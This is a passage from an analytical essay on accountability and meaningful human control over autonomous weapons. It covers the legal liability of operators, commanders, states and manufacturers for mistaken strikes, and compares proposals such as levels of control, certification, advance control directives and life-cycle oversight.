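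This definition is sensible for finding out who is responsible. It is less useful to a government that wants meaningful human control to protect civilians, since a weapon could satisfy both conditions while a war criminal was using it. The definition could instead require the weapon to respond to the reasons commanders ought to have, but people would then have to agree on what those reasons are. Tracing also has no clear threshold. If a commander knows a classifier's failure rate but not what it relies on, the definition does not settle whether that counts as understanding what the system can do.

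### The moral crumple zone

Attempts to avoid a responsibility gap can lead people to wrongly blame someone for what they could not control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and diverts attention from the people who designed and managed it.

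One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. News reports stressed that the crew had lost "cognitive control". But neither pilot could tell from his control stick what the other was doing. At one point the plane's angle was so extreme that the stall warning stopped, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the error. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

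Elish argues that the operators in her cases were blamed out of proportion to their knowledge and control, not that they were blameless. The pilots should have known how to recover from a stall, and at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made a partial meltdown worse by shutting off pumps. But the plant's operators had no direct display of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had put off dealing with a recurring fault. Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, so it cannot show how often operators are blamed disproportionately.

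Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones mostly right after a highly publicised accident, before investigators have worked out the causes.

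Military operators risk the same treatment. Douer and Meyer describe a "double bind" in which an organisation makes people responsible for a task without giving them the authority to carry it out. The person in the loop often scores low on their entropy measure. Even operators who have that authority may lack the information to use it well. A rule that a human is always responsible for a weapon can make this worse, because an armed force could comply by naming the operator as the responsible human and changing nothing else.

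Suppose an engineer reports that a munition's sensor confuses certain weather radars with military ones, and an official removes the warning to shorten the manual. An operator then launches the munition within the limits set by a commander, and a technician dies. The operator could not have known about the fault, but the official knew and could have passed the warning on. The operator is still the easiest person to identify and may be the first one newspapers name.

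## Who can be held legally liable?

A death in war can lead to a criminal trial, a claim by one state against another, or a civil suit, and each requires proof of different facts. Suppose the radar-hunting munition again strikes a civilian weather radar by mistake, this time destroying it and killing three of its staff. A prosecutor could charge the operator or the commander with a war crime. The victims' government could bring a claim against the state that launched the munition, and the families could sue the manufacturer. For the most part, lawyers can only predict how courts would treat these claims. By May 2025 no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, according to *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025).

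### The operator and the commander as perpetrators

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 generally requires "intent and knowledge" for the court's crimes. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who sets the munition to strike the weather radar clearly meets this test. So does one who wants to destroy a military radar but is practically certain that the munition will hit the weather radar instead.

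A commander who knew only that this might happen is harder to convict. For example, the manual may warn that the sensor sometimes confuses the two kinds of radar. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) distinguishes between recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law. Recklessness means foreseeing a harm and taking an unjustifiable risk of causing it, as when a commander has no good reason to run the risk but launches anyway, hoping the munition will hit the right radar. Dolus eventualis means foreseeing the harm and accepting that it may happen, as when the commander doesn't care which radar the munition hits.

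Lawyers disagree about whether either is enough. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), Article 30 excludes both, and the ICC confirmed this in its case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. SIPRI reports that many scholars agree about recklessness but that dolus eventualis remains in dispute. One reason is that the article on war crimes uses the word "intentionally", which may not mean the same as "intent and knowledge". Additional Protocol I instead covers attacks on civilians that someone commits "wilfully" and that cause death or serious injury. The ICRC's commentary and the Yugoslav tribunal take "wilfully" to include recklessness but not negligence. The same launch could therefore be a war crime under the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute:

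| The commander's state of mind | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit the weather radar | War crime | War crime |
| Was practically certain of hitting it | War crime | War crime |
| Knew of the risk and took it without justification | War crime, on the usual reading | Disputed; probably not |
| Should have known of the risk but did not | No war crime | No war crime |
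| Could not have known | No war crime | No war crime |

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Marta Bo of the Asser Institute argues that the crime of attacking civilians should be read to cover people who knowingly accept the risk that an attack may kill civilians, because this would better capture the wrong they do. (*Mens rea* is the mental element of a crime.) But she concludes that most cases would fail even under this broader reading, because working with machines changes what people notice and understand. An operator who trusts the munition's software, or whose manual leaves out the warning, may never become aware of the risk, and would then be at most negligent. Some countries punish negligent war crimes under their own laws, while others treat such carelessness as a disciplinary matter.

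Bo's broader reading would also need a limit, because almost every attack near civilians carries a known risk to them, and the proportionality rule permits some of these attacks. A crime of recklessness would have to cover only risks that a reasonable commander would have refused to take, so a court would again have to decide how much the commander should have found out.

The definition of the crime is a further obstacle to liability. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) points out that a mistaken strike is more likely to be an indiscriminate attack than a deliberate attack on civilians. Neither treaty defines a separate war crime of failing to distinguish between civilian and military targets, so the Yugoslav tribunal and the ICC have prosecuted indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. That approach suits a general who shells a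 town without aiming at anything in particular, since judges can infer that he was willing to hit its residents. A commander who chose a sensor designed to find military radars has much better evidence of a lawful aim.

An operator might also have a video link, see the weather radar and fail to stop the munition. Both treaties describe unlawful attacks as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" them. The Protocol also requires governments to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. The drafters of the Rome Statute dropped a general clause on omissions, and scholars disagree about the effect. Even where the law punishes omissions, it generally requires that the person could have acted, which excludes an operator whose link has failed. Failing to take precautions breaches international humanitarian law but is not in itself a war crime, although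 prosecutors may use it as evidence of intent.

Ordinary criminal law seldom fills these gaps, because lawful combatants are immune from prosecution for killings that comply with IHL. People without that status lack this immunity. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight 17, and held that mistaking the airliner for a military aircraft would not have excused them.

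### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Under Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, governments must require commanders to prevent breaches, make sure their forces know the rules, and start disciplinary or criminal proceedings against offenders. Under Article 86, superiors share responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not do everything feasible to prevent or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to military commanders who "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about their forces' crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

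These provisions differ in how much they require commanders to find out. Suppose an operator has been deliberately sending munitions against civilian radars. If a report about this lies unread on the commander's desk, the Yugoslav tribunal's test is met, because the commander had information that should have caused alarm. If no report exists because the commander never asked for one, that test might not be met. Under the Rome Statute, the court would ask whether a commander doing the job properly would have learned of the crimes. The Nuremberg judges applied a similar standard to Wilhelm List, who had failed to demand better reports.

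Negligence can therefore be enough to convict a superior, but not a direct perpetrator. Some lawyers have seen this as a way to hold commanders responsible for autonomous weapons. But a superior is liable only for a subordinate's crime, and a crime requires a guilty mind. A munition has no intentions and cannot stand trial, so when it hits the weather radar by mistake, there is no crime that the commander could have prevented. Some lawyers treat the munition as a subordinate anyway, but CCW governments have agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines and that nobody should describe these weapons as if they were human.

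The doctrine also requires "effective command and control". Commanders control soldiers through orders, training and the threat of punishment, none of which affects a munition. SIPRI discusses a proposal to define control over a weapon as close, real-time supervision with the ability to change its instructions or abort the attack. A commander could not exercise this kind of control over a munition without a radio link, so commanders would be hardest to hold liable for the weapons they control least.

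A careless commander can thus escape both forms of criminal liability, because he or she lacks the intent required of a perpetrator and has no subordinate who committed a crime for which a superior could be held responsible. Command responsibility still applies when a subordinate misuses the weapon, for instance if a commander ignores reports that an operator is loading the signals of civilian radars as targets.

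### Using command responsibility to define human control

Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes using the doctrine to decide how much control people need over autonomous weapons. Miller, a US Army lawyer, observes that commanders have never controlled each pull of a trigger. They are responsible for an operation because they plan it, set limits, train their forces and investigate suspected violations. He therefore defines meaningful human control as the control necessary for responsible command. A weapon's design must let commanders do three things:

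- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces
- limit at least the time and area in which it operates
- investigate effectively why it did something unexpected

This definition avoids treating a munition as a subordinate, because Miller uses command responsibility to set requirements for the weapon and its users. It is also more specific about information than most definitions of meaningful human control. A munition would fail Miller's test if investigators could not work out from its records why it attacked the weather radar.

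Miller argues that the duties to train, investigate and correct mistakes allow accountability even when a weapon does something nobody foresaw. The argument is more convincing for later strikes than for the first. Once an investigation has found that the munition confuses the two kinds of radar, a commander who launches it near another weather radar can no longer plead ignorance. But there might be nobody to hold liable for the first three deaths, even though the victims' families would learn what caused them.

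### The state that launched the munition

A state can be held responsible even if no commander is guilty. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which most lawyers regard as customary law, a state is responsible for conduct that breaches its obligations and is attributable to it. Attribution is simple in this case because soldiers are organs of the state, so their conduct counts as the state's even if they exceeded their orders. A soldier launched the munition, so the attack is attributable to the state even though software selected the radar. A state found responsible must stop the breach if it is continuing, offer assurances against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation.

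Whether the strike was a breach is more controversial. The 2001 articles do not require fault, but the rule the state is accused of breaking might. Under Additional Protocol I, civilians shall not be "the object of attack", which some lawyers take to cover only deliberate attacks. In a 2021 working paper quoted by SIPRI, the US stated that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland argued in 2017 that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, including when a malfunction causes them. On the American view, the families' government would have to find some failure besides the strike itself.

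A state might have breached its duty to take precautions, for example if its armed forces launched an autonomous munition without checking for weather radars nearby. It might also have failed to train the operator properly, or have broken Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a legal review of new weapons. Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol, and they do not have to publish the results of their reviews. Governments rarely bring claims over poor training or missing reviews unless these have led to a more serious violation.

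A country that supplied the munition could also be responsible. Under the 2001 articles, a state is responsible for aiding a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act, though lawyers dispute whether it must also intend to help. A supplier that knew its customer was using the munition against civilian radars would be much more likely to be held responsible than one that knew only about an occasional sensor error.

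The victims' families still depend heavily on their own government. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts generally give foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. Iran, for example, sued the United States at the court in 1989 over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, before the judges had ruled on who was responsible or whether the crew had taken adequate precautions. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

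### Developers and manufacturers

Developers decide which signals the munition will treat as a target, usually long before the attack. The most plausible criminal charge against them is aiding a war crime. The Rome Statute requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which would exclude nearly everyone who writes careless software. Prosecutors must also connect the developer's work to an armed conflict, which is difficult if the work ended before the war began. They would have a stronger case against a developer who sent out new target profiles during the fighting, knowing that the armed force meant to use them against civilians.

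Even then, prosecutors would have to work out who did what. One team may have labelled the training data, another designed the classifier and a third adapted it for a different customer. The commander may then have changed its settings. The official in the earlier example contributed to the deaths by removing a warning to shorten the manual, but if no one who used the munition committed a war crime, the official cannot be liable for aiding one.

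A civil suit does not require proof of a crime. In a product liability suit, claimants typically have to show that a defect in the product caused their injury. The defect may be in the design, the manufacture of a particular item or the warnings that came with it. The families could argue that a sensor that confuses weather radars with military ones has a defective design, or that the manufacturer should have warned its customers.

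In the United States, the government-contractor defence often blocks such claims. The Supreme Court established it in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine drowned in a crashed helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards against the water. A manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The defence would probably succeed if the maker of the munition had reported the sensor's errors and the Pentagon had bought the weapon anyway, but it would fail if the maker had hidden the test results.

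The law may also bar claims that arise from combat. Relatives of people killed by the Vincennes sued the US government and companies that had helped to build the Aegis system. A US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that federal law bars suits over the armed forces' combat activities in wartime and that the relatives could not avoid this bar by suing the companies. Other countries have different rules, but courts where the victims live may have no power over a manufacturer. Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for people involved in using fully autonomous weapons.

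### Crootof's "war torts"

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes that states pay for harm caused by autonomous weapons even when no one is criminally liable. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer must compensate the victim. Crootof argues that autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship, without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She thinks no one can, or should, be criminally liable in such cases, because a criminal conviction is a judgement that someone is guilty of a moral wrong. She also doubts that a ban on autonomous weapons would succeed.

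She proposes treating a serious violation of IHL by an autonomous weapon as a "war tort" for which the state that used it is responsible. Liability would be strict, so the state would have to pay even if everyone involved had been careful. The families of the weather radar's staff would not need to prove what the commander knew or why the classifier made its mistake. Many legal systems treat explosives and other dangerous activities similarly, requiring those who choose to create an unusual risk to pay for the harm it causes.

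A state could still argue, as the United States does in its working paper, that an accidental strike is not a violation. In 2022, Crootof proposed a broader scheme under which states would pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. This would avoid the argument about violations and remove an odd result of the earlier scheme, under which a family might receive compensation if an autonomous munition killed a relative, but not if a similar mistake with artillery did.

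Strict liability is attractive because it compensates victims and gives governments a financial reason to test their weapons, but the incentive might be weak. In an invented example, a state launches 1,000 munitions costing $100,000 each, one kills a civilian by mistake, and the state pays the family $2 million. The compensation adds 2% to the cost of the munitions. A better sensor that prevented the death would save the state money only if it cost less than $2,000 per munition. Governments would also have to agree to the scheme, and those that expect to use many autonomous weapons have the most to lose. Some victims want a public finding of guilt more than money, and strict liability would not provide one.

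### Logs, test records and access to them

Most of these claims depend on records that the armed force or the manufacturer holds. An investigator would want to know who launched the munition, with which software version and target profile, over what area and for how long. A recording of the signal it received would show whether it had homed in on the weather radar or had gone off course. Test reports, the legal review and the manual would show what the users could have known. If the manual prohibited launches near weather radars, a commander who disregarded it would find it hard to claim ignorance.

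Some of this could be easier to prove with autonomous weapons than with soldiers, whose memories are unreliable. SIPRI describes hopes of turning the "black box" into a "glass box" that records what a system did and on what basis. Britain told CCW governments in 2018 that automatic recording might improve accountability. With the recorded signal and the exact software version, investigators could run the classifier again, see whether it repeated the mistake, and check whether earlier tests should have revealed it. They would not necessarily have to explain the neural network to do this.

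A munition that dives on its target usually destroys itself, along with any log on board. It would need to transmit its records before impact or carry a recorder that could survive the explosion. The operator's equipment could at least store the launch settings and a copy of the software. Developers would also have to keep old versions, because an updated classifier might not repeat the mistake.

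Records are useful only to people who can obtain them. International humanitarian law requires governments to investigate suspected war crimes but does not specify how, and governments rarely share details of their investigations. Critics quoted by SIPRI say that internal inquiries favour military sources over civilian ones, treat each incident in isolation, and too readily conclude that a death was a regrettable accident. Outside investigators usually depend on the state's cooperation unless they act under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. The Pentagon's long silence about the school in Minab shows that the public may learn little even after an investigation.

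Missing records affect some claims more than others. A criminal court must acquit if there is reasonable doubt about what the commander knew, so a lost log may protect a guilty person. In a claim against the state for failing to take precautions, judges could draw conclusions from a refusal to hand over evidence. Under Crootof's scheme, the families would mainly need to show whose munition it was, and fragments at the site might be enough.

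### Does existing law suffice?

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, defends existing law by comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers. As Bo summarises his argument, a soldier commits no crime by attacking a civilian vehicle in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank, or when a normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks the liability gap created by autonomous weapons is troubling only if it is larger than the one that already exists, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do. Others add that the law need not mention human control. According to an article by West Point's Modern War Institute, the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require such control, but it does require every weapon to comply with existing rules.

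Bo replies that Heller's comparison is hard to make because few statistics exist on how often human targeting goes wrong. Many errors also result from people and software influencing each other, so it is misleading to classify them as either human or machine errors. She accepts that a gap exists in ordinary warfare but denies that it is inevitable. She thinks it persists partly because the law focuses on intended harm and governments lack the will to deal with other kinds. Automation adds people and steps, which makes it easier for each person to believe that someone else was responsible. She also worries that courts may respond by blaming the nearest operator.

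A lower error rate might not reduce the number of deaths for which nobody is liable, because more attacks can mean more mistakes overall, as with longer target lists. If autonomous weapons were wrong half as often as soldiers but allowed ten times as many attacks, there would be five times as many mistakes. Heller could then say that each attack had become safer even though, as Bo could point out, more families had nobody to hold liable.

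Heller and Crootof are right that nobody should go to prison for a strike that no careful person could have foreseen. The case for changing the law is stronger when a commander or an official knew of a specific defect and ignored it, since the ICC may be unable to convict even then. Compensation does not require anyone to be guilty. If governments accepted Switzerland's position on malfunctions, the state that launched the munition would owe reparation for the weather radar and its staff, even without a new treaty on war torts. The victims' government would still need a court with the power to order reparation.

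## What would give commanders and operators enough knowledge to be in control?

Several writers have proposed ways to give people the knowledge to prevent a death, whereas courts and compensation schemes deal with it afterwards. This is becoming more urgent because, as the ICRC warned in 2026, armed forces are loosening the limits on where and against what they use autonomous weapons. The proposals differ mainly on whether people should make the important judgement just before a strike, at launch, or months earlier in a laboratory or simulator.

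### Strict control by default

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, think no single standard suits every weapon. A rule strict enough for a city would forbid existing defences against rockets, while a rule loose enough for those defences would let a weapon hunt among civilians. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, distinguished five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

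1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

The default would be level 1 or 2. Governments could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules based on the weapon's mission, its surroundings and how it works. For instance, level 4 may be enough if a system defends a crewed ship against missiles, and level 3 may be enough if planners have already identified the target. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would count in favour of stricter control. Level 5 would never be acceptable.

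Under this model, operators need understandable information about how the software processes its data and why it is about to attack or recommend an attack, as well as training in the software's limits. A government would break the rule if it used a weapon at a lower level of control without an agreed exception.

The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters most when an operator hesitates. In an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, a hypothetical Reaper drone gives its operator 15 seconds to authorise a strike on a vehicle approaching a residential area. The drone fires while the operator is still deliberating, killing six civilians. At level 3, it would not have fired without the operator's approval.

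A strict default is sensible when nobody can be sure how a weapon will behave, because it puts the burden on governments that want less control, but negotiating each exception could take years. Like the "loop" labels, the levels don't account for what the person knows. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender were at level 3 or above. Bode (2026) similarly said in informal exchanges at the United Nations that having people present when a weapon is used does not guarantee human judgement. Amoroso and Tamburrini's requirement for explanations is meant to prevent approvals without judgement, but existing explanation methods often cannot meet it.

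### Certifying the target and the weapon

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks people are at their worst in the last seconds before a strike. One of her examples is from 1994, when American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a nearby radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the pilots did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

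Cummings's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) proposes "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and state under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed force would have to prove that the weapon is secure against hacking and can identify and attack the target better than people could in similar circumstances. A weapon that did no better than a person would fail, however closely someone supervised it. Cummings would also end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

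Cummings gives the Tomahawk cruise missile as an example of a weapon that passes, when it is used against mapped buildings and bridges. The strike in Minab shows how little this guarantees, since a Tomahawk probably hit the school, apparently because a target record was outdated. Cummings accepts that target certification can fail, as it did when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Cummings says it is at least clear who is accountable, but the Pentagon's silence about Minab makes that doubtful.

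Comparing a weapon with people also requires a lot of data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews misidentify 2% of targets in a certain setting and a weapon misidentifies 1%. Testers would need about 1,000 independent trials to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the weapon's rate is below 2%. They would also need to know the crews' error rate, and Bo has pointed out that few statistics exist on human targeting.

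### Advance control directives

Some weapons act too fast for anyone to follow, while others do so little for so long that their operators stop paying attention. Devitt borrows a solution from medicine. In an advance care directive, patients record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would record what a commander authorises a weapon to do while nobody can intervene. It would work as follows:

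1. The commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts rehearse possible scenarios. They slow down simulations of fast weapons and speed up those of slow ones.
2. The commander signs a directive that sets out the permitted missions, the expected terrain and weather, the weapon's vulnerabilities, the acceptable risks, and who is responsible for each function.
3. During the operation, the weapon compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and acts within the limits they set.
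4. The weapon records its actions, and the commander uses the record to improve the next directive.

People could watch a nine-hour search in nine minutes at sixty times normal speed. A 20-second engagement slowed to a tenth of normal speed would last more than three minutes, long enough for them to discuss each step.

The commander who signs the directive would need detailed knowledge of the weapon, including how it reasons and what makes it stop. More senior commanders would need a summary of the main decision points. Devitt argues that commanders who receive only partial information, chosen to suit someone else's agenda, cannot be morally responsible for what they sign. The official in the earlier example would have undermined the directive in this way by removing a warning from the manual.

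Devitt admits that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways that nobody discussed. She thinks weapons may be easier to plan for, because designers can limit their functions and a weapon cannot change its mind. But a weapon that follows its directive perfectly will also follow it in situations nobody foresaw, unless it can detect that they are different. Devitt says it is very hard to know in advance when an AI system's output is untrustworthy. A directive would be safer if it listed a few conditions for a strike and required the weapon to hold fire in all others. Even then, the weapon could misclassify a bus as something that meets the conditions.

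### Commander's intent

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) adopt Devitt's phrase "meaningful human command" but base it on mission command, a doctrine that NATO and many Western armies use. Under mission command, commanders explain an operation's purpose, intended result and limits, and let their subordinates choose the method. Hepworth and colleagues would treat autonomous machines as subordinates too. They argue that constant supervision requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and gives up much of the speed that armies buy autonomous machines to gain.

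In one fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment before speed, and orders the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle repeats the order back. On the way, dust slows the vehicle, adding 2–3% to the journey, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves this afterwards, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

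Under this proposal, commanders must know what the machine can do before they give an order, and must afterwards receive reports when it reaches a limit. These reports could help with weapons. For example, a commander could order a munition to report any vehicle that stops near a radar, and to attack only after the commander replies.

However, the vehicle's behaviour when its link fails is a poor model for weapons. If the vehicle had waited for permission, the patient might have died. A munition that abandons its attack may lose a military advantage but does not kill a civilian. If the munition searched beyond its permitted area because nobody answered, it would exceed the limit on which the commander's legal judgement depended, and approval afterwards could not make that judgement cover the wider search. Hepworth and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing for vehicles that carry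 supplies or casualties than for weapons that choose what to strike.

Both forms of meaningful human command also rely heavily on decisions made before launch, and Sari (2026) gives a legal reason to doubt that reliance. He divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and picking out the particular person or object. He argues that the duty concerns the actual target, so nobody can fully meet it when activating a weapon that has not yet found one. The ICRC, by contrast, wants users to assess every possible strike at activation. If Sari is right, some verification must happen after activation, though not necessarily by a person.

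### Judgements spread over a weapon's life

In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco describes control as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators. Trabucco also wrote three articles for the journal International Law Studies, one on each stage of a weapon's life. Each group needs different knowledge:

- Developers need to know the legal rules the weapon must follow, so lawyers should work with them from the beginning.
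- Commanders need to know, before planning an attack, how the weapon is likely to fail in particular conditions. They do not need to write code, just as they do not need to know the physics of a bullet.
- Operators need to see what the weapon is doing in time to intervene, but Trabucco thinks they may have the least control of the three.

According to Devitt, Australia's 2019 list of controls runs from design and testing through training and government approval to targeting permissions, and it requires an auditable record of decisions.

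The main objection is that each person may have only part of the necessary knowledge. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, argues that distributing responsibility among commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers creates an "accountability void", because no single person sufficiently understands or controls the system. For example, the engineer may know that the munition confuses civilian and military radars, and the commander may know that there is a weather station in the search area, but neither knows that the attack is dangerous.

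Trabucco replies that governments must specify who exercises judgement, when and where, instead of giving vague assurances of human control. In her earlier essay for the Modern War Institute, she also denied suggesting that all the stages together necessarily amount to meaningful control. Her reply answers the complaint that nobody has a defined task. But people can complete their tasks and still fail to pass on what they know, as reportedly happened with the analyst's note about the Minab site.

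A better version of the life-cycle view would therefore make one person responsible for gathering the information before each use. The commander is the obvious choice, because people don't know both the weapon and the place until that stage. Developers would have to give the commander a list of known failures, and intelligence staff would have to say which of them could occur in the area. A launch without that comparison would count as a failure of control, even if nobody died. This proposal is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

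### What the screen should show and what training should cover

Operators can react differently to the same information depending on how the screen presents it. Trabucco gives the example of a system that reports a 95% chance that a target is an enemy. An operator might respond differently if the screen stressed the 5% chance that it is not. Showing both figures would be fairer, but the operator also needs to know how reliable the estimate is.

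Devitt recommends showing probabilities as ranges. Suppose one system has been right in 16 of 20 trials and another in 1,600 of 2,000. A screen could truthfully display 80% for both, but the 95% confidence interval is about 58–92% for the first and 78–82% for the second. Such ranges can make commanders hesitate, but Devitt cites research in which training in uncertain information, without time pressure, helped people make faster decisions later.

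The crew of the Vincennes needed to see whether the aircraft was climbing, and the Patriot crew needed to know that making the launchers ready would fire a missile. These accidents suggest that a display should also make clear what the weapon will do if the operator does nothing, and how long the operator has to change that. It should warn the operator when the weapon is in untested conditions.

Training should cover both the weapon's normal operation and its known mistakes, such as the false alarms that Patriot crews had seldom practised recognising. A simulator could insert the errors that testers have found, such as a weather radar with a military signal, and measure how many each operator catches. UNIDIR (2026) has designed a field manual that could supply the settings, with realistic air, land and sea scenarios, each with questions about compliance with IHL. Experiments have not yet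 shown how much such training reduces automation bias, but measuring each operator's results would at least identify those who are not ready to use the weapon.

### Stop functions at high speed

Cummings notes that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act. Judgement takes much longer. A missile that appears 15 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second will arrive in 50 seconds. It covers 150 metres in the half-second the operator takes to react, and three kilometres if the operator spends ten seconds checking whether it is an aircraft. If several missiles arrive together, the operator cannot check each one.

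A button that cancels a single shot is less useful than being able to switch off automatic fire beforehand, for example when a friendly aircraft is due to return. The operator can make that decision minutes in advance, but needs information about air traffic in the whole area.

The difficulty with slow weapons is keeping the operator alert. The Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat that Devitt describes, condenses uneventful hours in its log and switches to remote operation when a person needs to oversee collision avoidance. A loitering munition could similarly notify its operator when it finds a possible target and wait for a reply. This would work only if its software recognised when to notify the operator and its radio link still worked. If the link failed, the munition would have to abandon the attack, because the operator could no longer stop it.

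### Legal reviews, procurement and retesting

The review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons is a chance to find these problems before anyone uses the weapon. Amoroso argues that reviewers of autonomous weapons must examine what the system can do, as well as whether the weapon is lawful in itself. They would therefore need the test results and a description of where the weapon is meant to be used. Reviewers who approved a classifier for the open sea would still know little about how it would perform in a city.

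GIGA calls reviews before deployment "meaningless" for systems that evolve unpredictably during use. This is a good argument against weapons that keep learning after launch, but if the software stays fixed between updates, reviewers can examine each version. Trabucco proposes that commanders oversee updates and further tests, with a new legal review if a system has changed substantially. "Substantially" needs a definition, which should clearly include new target types, sensors or surroundings. It should also include retraining, which can change any of the classifier's outputs.

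A better average score is not enough reason to approve an update. Suppose 90% of the test images show open ground and 10% show woodland. An update raises accuracy on open ground from 96% to 99% but lowers it in woodland from 86% to 70%. Overall accuracy rises from 95% to about 96%, while the error rate in woodland more than doubles. Testers should therefore report results for each kind of surroundings, and commanders should learn about the drop in woodland accuracy before they use the new version. Rerunning tests on recorded images is fairly cheap, but it cannot reveal mistakes in conditions that nobody recorded.

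Armed forces have the most power to demand such information before they sign a contract. According to SIPRI (2026), procurement is when they specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. A contract could require the supplier to hand over test results, disclose known failures and give notice of every update. SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* warns that procurement can serve this purpose only if governments deliberately structure it that way. Governments are also changing their procedures to buy AI faster. SIPRI adds that suppliers now include start-ups and that armed forces lack staff who understand AI. A ministry might therefore receive a thorough test report but have nobody who could spot a flaw in it.

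### A ship's missile defence and a munition that searches for hours

The proposals are easier to judge when applied to two very different weapons. One is an automatic gun like the Phalanx, which has seconds to stop a missile approaching a warship. The other is a radar-hunting munition that searches for several hours and may lose its radio link.

| Proposal | Ship's missile defence | Munition that searches for hours |
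|---|---|---|
| Strict control by default | Acceptable with a supervisor who can override it | A person must choose each target, which rules out attacks without a link |
| Certification | Works well if tests cover the expected missiles and aircraft | Can establish how well it finds radars, but not who will be beside them |
| Advance control directive | Can fix when automatic fire is allowed | Helps if the munition can detect unplanned conditions and then hold fire |
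| Commander's intent | Adds little, because there is no time for reports | Dangerous if the munition may exceed its limits when the link fails |
| Life-cycle view | Shows who must test, set up and supervise the gun | Shows who must set its limits, but not how strict they should be |

Amoroso and Tamburrini's model handles the two weapons best because it requires a different kind of control for each. It has a serious drawback for the munition, because it would prohibit the kind of independent search for which armed forces buy a Harpy. A government could reasonably ask for an exception over an empty stretch of sea, where the operator would learn little from a link that they didn't already know at launch. The model would not allow one, because it treats level 5 as incompatible with meaningful control everywhere. This ban is too strict if knowledge is what makes control meaningful, though someone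 who thinks a person must choose every target will disagree.

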